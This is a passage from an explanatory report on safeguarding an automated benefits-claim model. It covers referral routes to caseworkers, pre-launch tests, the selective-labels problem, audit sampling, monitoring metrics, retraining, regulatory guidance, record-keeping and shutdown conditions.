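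A separate threshold for each group is less promising. To refer 11% of each group, the office would send about 23 shared-account claims to caseworkers instead of 60. Fewer people would wait, but the model would decide 37 more claims from a group it already handles badly. A stricter threshold would not help much either, since the model makes most of the remaining errors with high confidence.

Thresholds based on race or sex also carry a legal risk. Sargeant and colleagues list group-specific thresholds among the alternatives to hiding predictions. But treating people differently because of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, for which UK law allows almost no justification. A rule based on a fact in the file, such as a shared account, is safer. If that rule affects mostly women, the office would still need evidence that it is proportionate.

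The office could get that evidence by sending a caseworker every shared-account claim that the model would reject. Suppose this adds 40 reviews a day, and 14 of those claims are valid. If caseworkers make no mistakes, the reviews cost 800 units and the wait does 420 units of harm to the 14 valid claimants, but the office prevents 14,000 units of harm. The referral rate for shared accounts rises from 30% to 50%, yet the group is much better off, so equal referral rates are a poor target on their own.

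Claimants should also be able to skip the model, since they may know their file is misleading. The office should offer this on the form and by phone before the model decides, and say how long a review will take. If the wait is three weeks, only people with savings can afford to choose a review. For an identity check such as Jharkhand's, the shop should let people skip the scanner, accept another proof of identity, and hand over the food the same day. Inspectors can check a sample of these sales for fraud by visiting the households.

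## Testing the route and watching it in use

A rule that sends doubtful rejections to a caseworker protects claimants only if the software applies it every time. The benefits office can test most of the route before launch. Some faults appear only later, when the claims, the model or the staff change, so the office also needs measurements that would reveal them.

### Tests before launch

| Test | What the office does | What counts as a pass |
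|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Runs the model on every claim for ten days while caseworkers decide them all without seeing its answers | Coverage is near 85%, and the upper 95% confidence limit for selective risk is below 3% |
| Cases that must leave | Submits invented claims for every entry on the bypass list and every signal | Every claim on the list reaches the right person with the right reason |
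| Lost signal | Cuts off, delays and freezes the confidence score | The model decides nothing without a fresh score, and staff get an alert within five minutes |
| Surge | Sends double the usual referrals through a test copy of the queue | The alert goes off before noon, the person on duty starts the surge plan alone, and urgent claims meet their deadlines |

The silent run shows how the model does on current claims without putting anyone at risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, includes this method as "shadow deployment" in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In ten days the benefits office's model would keep about 8,500 claims. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so the office should have experienced staff carefully check a random 1,500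 of these. The model passes if they find 31 errors (an upper confidence limit of about 2.8%) but fails if they find 40 (about 3.5%).

A silent run can't show how caseworkers handle referrals, because nobody receives one. The office needs a small live trial for that.

The invented claims should go through the whole route, because a model can abstain correctly and the claim can still end up in an inbox that nobody reads. A single miss on the bypass list is a fault to fix, however many other claims were routed correctly. Signals that depend on a model's judgement need a target rate instead, such as referring at least 95% of letters with the end date removed. Even if the router refers all 60 such letters in a test, it could still miss up to 5% of similar letters in use. The test set also needs ordinary claims that should stay with the model, because otherwise a router that refers everything would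 pass.

Testing the router with the score removed can expose a fault that ordinary tests miss. In most programming languages, a missing score may be stored as "not a number", a special value for which any above-or-below comparison is false. A router that refers a claim if its score is below 95% will therefore let the model decide a claim with no score, while a router that lets the model decide only if the score is at least 95% will refer it. The two rules give the same result for every valid score, so the office will see the difference only when the score is missing.

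### Errors that nobody sees

After launch, caseworkers review about 150 of the day's 1,000 claims. They could correct every error in those claims and still not know about the 17 or 18 errors among the 850 that the model decided. Appeals reveal some wrongful rejections, but many people don't appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a wrongful approval.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies cases where the decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge grants bail. If a model would release someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether the model was right. A bank likewise never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.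 In medicine, only some patients get the definitive test, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites research in which leaving out the untested patients substantially biased estimates of a model's performance.

The benefits office can test its route more easily than the court can, because a caseworker can usually find the right answer to an old claim by reading the file and making some calls. Where the outcome never happened, an organisation has to use indirect methods. One, used by Lakkaraju and colleagues, compares lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 800, and the strict officer approves 600, of whom 36 default. The bank takes the lenient officer's 800 borrowers and removes the 200 that the model rates as riskiest. If 24 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the model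 did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

This comparison uses only real outcomes, so it can't cover applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. It also fails if the lenient officer gets the safer applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences between decision-makers to train models as well as evaluate them.

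Another method is to show decision-makers the model's recommendation in a random selection of cases, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes. A person still makes every decision, so a court can use this method where the law forbids automation. Comparing decisions made with and without the recommendations shows whether they help. The comparison gives only a range of possible results for the model deciding alone, because some outcomes remain unknown.

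### How many kept claims to audit

The benefits office can find its hidden errors by auditing a random sample of the claims the model kept. At an error rate of 2.1%, 20 audits a day for 20 days should find about eight errors. If the error rate has doubled, they should find about 16. With only five audits a day, the office would expect two errors normally and four after a doubling, which is too small a difference to tell from chance.

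| Audits in 20 days | Errors expected at 2.1% | Errors expected at 4.2% | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 5 errors | About 6% | About 40% |
| 400 | 8 | 16 | 14 errors | About 4% | About 76% |

A sudden failure shows up sooner. Three or more errors in one day's 20 audits would happen by chance about twice a year, but on four days out of five if the error rate jumped to 20%.

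The 20 ordinary claims that caseworkers decide each day to stay in practice can also serve as these audits, if the office draws them at random from the claims the model has decided and hides the model's answers. When a caseworker and the model disagree, either could be wrong. If caseworkers get 4% of these claims wrong and the model gets 2% wrong, 400 audits will include about 16 caseworker errors and eight model errors. A senior caseworker should settle each disagreement, about one a day, and also check a few of the agreements in case both were wrong.

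The sample must include every kind of decision made without a person. The Texas exam agency's random check apparently left out essays that got an automatic zero. The office should also look at which claims contain the errors. About 66 of the 400 audited claims would come from people who share a bank account, and those claims would contain seven or eight of the eight errors, so the office would discover the problem with shared accounts if it didn't already know about it.

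If an audit costs the same as an ordinary review, twenty audits a day cost 400 units. A doubled error rate would cost 7,000 units a day until someone noticed it.

### What to watch

| Measure | Change | What it may mean | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rises | Easier claims, an overconfident model or a broken signal | Run a fixed set of old claims and compare the scores |
| Coverage | Falls | New kinds of claim or missing data | Read 20 of the extra referrals |
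| Selective risk, from the audits | Rises | The model is out of date, or the threshold is too low | Find the type of claim affected and send it to caseworkers |
| Caseworkers' error rate | Rises | Rushed reviews, harder claims or unclear rules | Compare the time spent on right and wrong decisions |
| Agreement between caseworkers and the model | Rises | A better model, or caseworkers copying its answers | Give caseworkers some claims that the model got wrong |
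| Agreement between caseworkers and the model | Falls | The rules or the claims have changed | Have a senior caseworker settle a sample |
| Waiting time, average and longest | Rises | Too few staff, a surge or claims that nobody picks up | Look at the oldest claims first |
| Claims sent back or abandoned | Rises | The wrong destination, a poor handover note or a wait too long for claimants | Ring some of the people who gave up |

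The office should split these figures by group, since referral rates and waits can differ widely between groups. It can measure caseworkers' errors by having a second caseworker decide a random sample of referred claims without seeing the first decision.

Agreement between the model and caseworkers is easy to misread. On referred claims, the model is wrong 18% of the time and caseworkers 4%. If their errors are unrelated, they should agree on about 79% of these claims. If agreement rises to 95%, the model may have become much better, or caseworkers may have found a way to see its answers. The office can use claims with known answers to find out which.

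A fall in referrals shortens the queue and saves money on reviews, but the extra errors can cost more than the office saves. Suppose the model becomes overconfident and starts deciding 60 of the 100 daily claims in band C itself instead of referring them, so referrals fall from 150 to 90. The office saves 1,200 units a day on reviews. But the model gets about seven of those 60 claims wrong, where caseworkers would have got two or three wrong, and the extra errors cost about 1,900 units.

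The random audits probably wouldn't reveal this, because selective risk rises only from 2.1% to 2.7%. The daily referral count would reveal it within a day, since it normally stays between about 125 and 175. The office should investigate an unexplained fall in referrals as quickly as a rise, starting with the claims it would have referred a week earlier. A fall can also mean that claimants can no longer find the button to ask for a person.

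### A new model needs a new threshold

An updated model can be more accurate overall and still make more errors on the claims it keeps. Suppose a new version reduces the errors on 1,000 claims from 44.5 to 35, but its confidence is above the old threshold for 960 of them. If 30 of the 35 errors are among those 960, selective risk rises from 2.1% to 3.1%.

Before switching to the new version, the office should run it on recent claims with known answers without acting on its results, choose a new threshold, and repeat the tests with invented claims. It should keep the old version ready to use.

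A supplier may change the model without involving the office. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that another company may update the AI inside a medical device after it goes on sale. An office that can't lock the model version by contract can run the same 200 old claims every morning and compare the answers and scores with the previous day's. A language model can give different answers to the same claim even when nothing has changed, so the office first needs to know how much the answers normally vary.

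Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned updates, and how it will test them, in its initial application for approval. Any organisation could write a similar plan and name in it who chooses the new threshold.

### Retraining on referred cases

Caseworkers' decisions, though readily available as training data, cover only the claims on which the old model had low confidence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates something narrower than what its users want to know. Here, the office wants to know whether any given claim is valid, but the new model would learn to predict validity only among those low-confidence claims.

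Suppose 80% of all claims are valid but only half of the referred ones are. A model trained on the referred claims will start from a 50% chance that a claim is valid, and may underestimate that chance for ordinary claims. It would then refer more claims, and their results would go into the next round of training.

Confident mistakes create a different loop. If the office has no special rule for shared accounts, no caseworker sees the claims that the model confidently rejects by mistake. No correction enters the training data, so nothing in it would correct the next model. Treating the model's own decisions as correct would be worse, because each day's training data would then include 16 wrong labels on the 140 shared-account claims that the model kept.

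The random audits can break both loops. The office audits 20 of 850 kept claims a day, so each audited claim should count as 42.5 claims in training, while each referred claim counts as one. In a year of 250 working days, the office collects 5,000 audited claims and 37,500 referred ones. It should keep some of the audited claims out of training to test the new model on them.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests filling in some missing outcomes with people's judgements where those judgements are consistent. That saves work, but if every caseworker misreads joint statements in the same way, the model will learn the same mistake.

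### What official guidance covers

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes comparing a model's output with real outcomes, monitoring the model as customers and markets change, and considering whether to recalibrate or redevelop it when errors keep exceeding the bank's own limits. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get things changed.

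The guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Its definition of a model leaves out simple fixed rules, so a bank that monitors only what the guidance covers could fail to monitor a rule of this kind used as its fallback. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which fits a bank's losses better than the harm to an applicant who loses a home.

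In March 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a broader review, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. A fallback route needs monitoring in at least the first three, because a model can remain accurate while its queue grows or its reviewers stop thinking about the cases.

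The review lists problems more than it offers methods. Participants complained that they lacked trusted standards, correct answers to compare outputs with, and a clear plan for what to do when something looked wrong. They also wanted thresholds that trigger a review or a correction, but the right values depend heavily on the use.

In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA said medical device manufacturers should generally have a plan to identify and respond to changes in performance after a device goes on sale (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The draft was still not final at the start of October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA's August paper on generative AI is for discussion only and creates no requirements (FDA,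 *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

The benefits office has to decide for itself how many audits to do and at what point to switch the model off, because nothing above specifies either. It should preferably decide before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the system running.

### What to record

For each claim, the office needs to record:

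- the form as the claimant submitted it, and any values the software filled in
- the versions of the model, the router and the threshold
- the model's answer and score, even if nobody used them
- the reason the claim left the model, or the fact that it stayed
- each destination, with the times the claim arrived and left
- who decided it, what they decided and whether they had seen the model's answer
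- any appeal, audit or later correction
- whether the office picked the claim at random for an audit, and the chance of picking it.

The last item makes it possible to weight the audited claims correctly in training. Whether the caseworker saw the model's answer matters too, because a decision that copies the model is poor evidence that the model was right.

Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across several systems. Using the same claim number in every system solves much of this problem. The office can test the logs by picking ten settled claims and asking someone from another team to explain what happened to each. Logs also hold private information, so the office should restrict access to them and delete them after a set period.

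### When to switch the model off

Some conditions should stop the model automatically. The person on duty should handle the rest.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| No fresh confidence score, or the log has stopped | The software stops the model and holds new claims |
| The model decides a claim on the bypass list | Stop the model for that type of claim and search for earlier cases |
| Three errors in one day's 20 audits | Audit 50 more kept claims the same day, and stop the model if at least five are wrong |
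| 14 errors in 20 days of audits | Let the model decide only the types of claim that still pass, and send its other rejections to caseworkers |
| Referrals outside 125–175 for two days with no known cause | Return to the previous version of the model |

The responses differ because stopping the model completely would quickly create a backlog. Without the model, all 1,000 daily claims need a person, and the five caseworkers can review 200 a day between them. After five days, 4,000 claims would be waiting. The team normally has time for about 30 extra reviews a day, so clearing the backlog by hand would take more than six months.

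Holding the claims until the model works again avoids most of those reviews, but claimants still wait. Suppose the error rate doubles and the office holds the 850 claims a day that the model would have kept. If seven in ten are valid, and each day that a valid claim waits does 10 units of harm, a one-day stop causes about 6,000 units of harm and prevents 7,000, while a two-day stop causes about 18,000 and prevents only 14,000. If the error rate rises to 20%, a stop still prevents more harm than it causes after two working weeks.

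An office that can only shut a faulty model off or leave it running will be tempted to leave it running, so it should also rehearse partial responses, especially returning to the previous version. Before it restarts the model, it should know the cause, test the repair on the claims that went wrong, and run the model for a few days without acting on its decisions. It also has to reopen the claims that the model decided while the fault lasted, which it can find only if the record shows which version decided each one.
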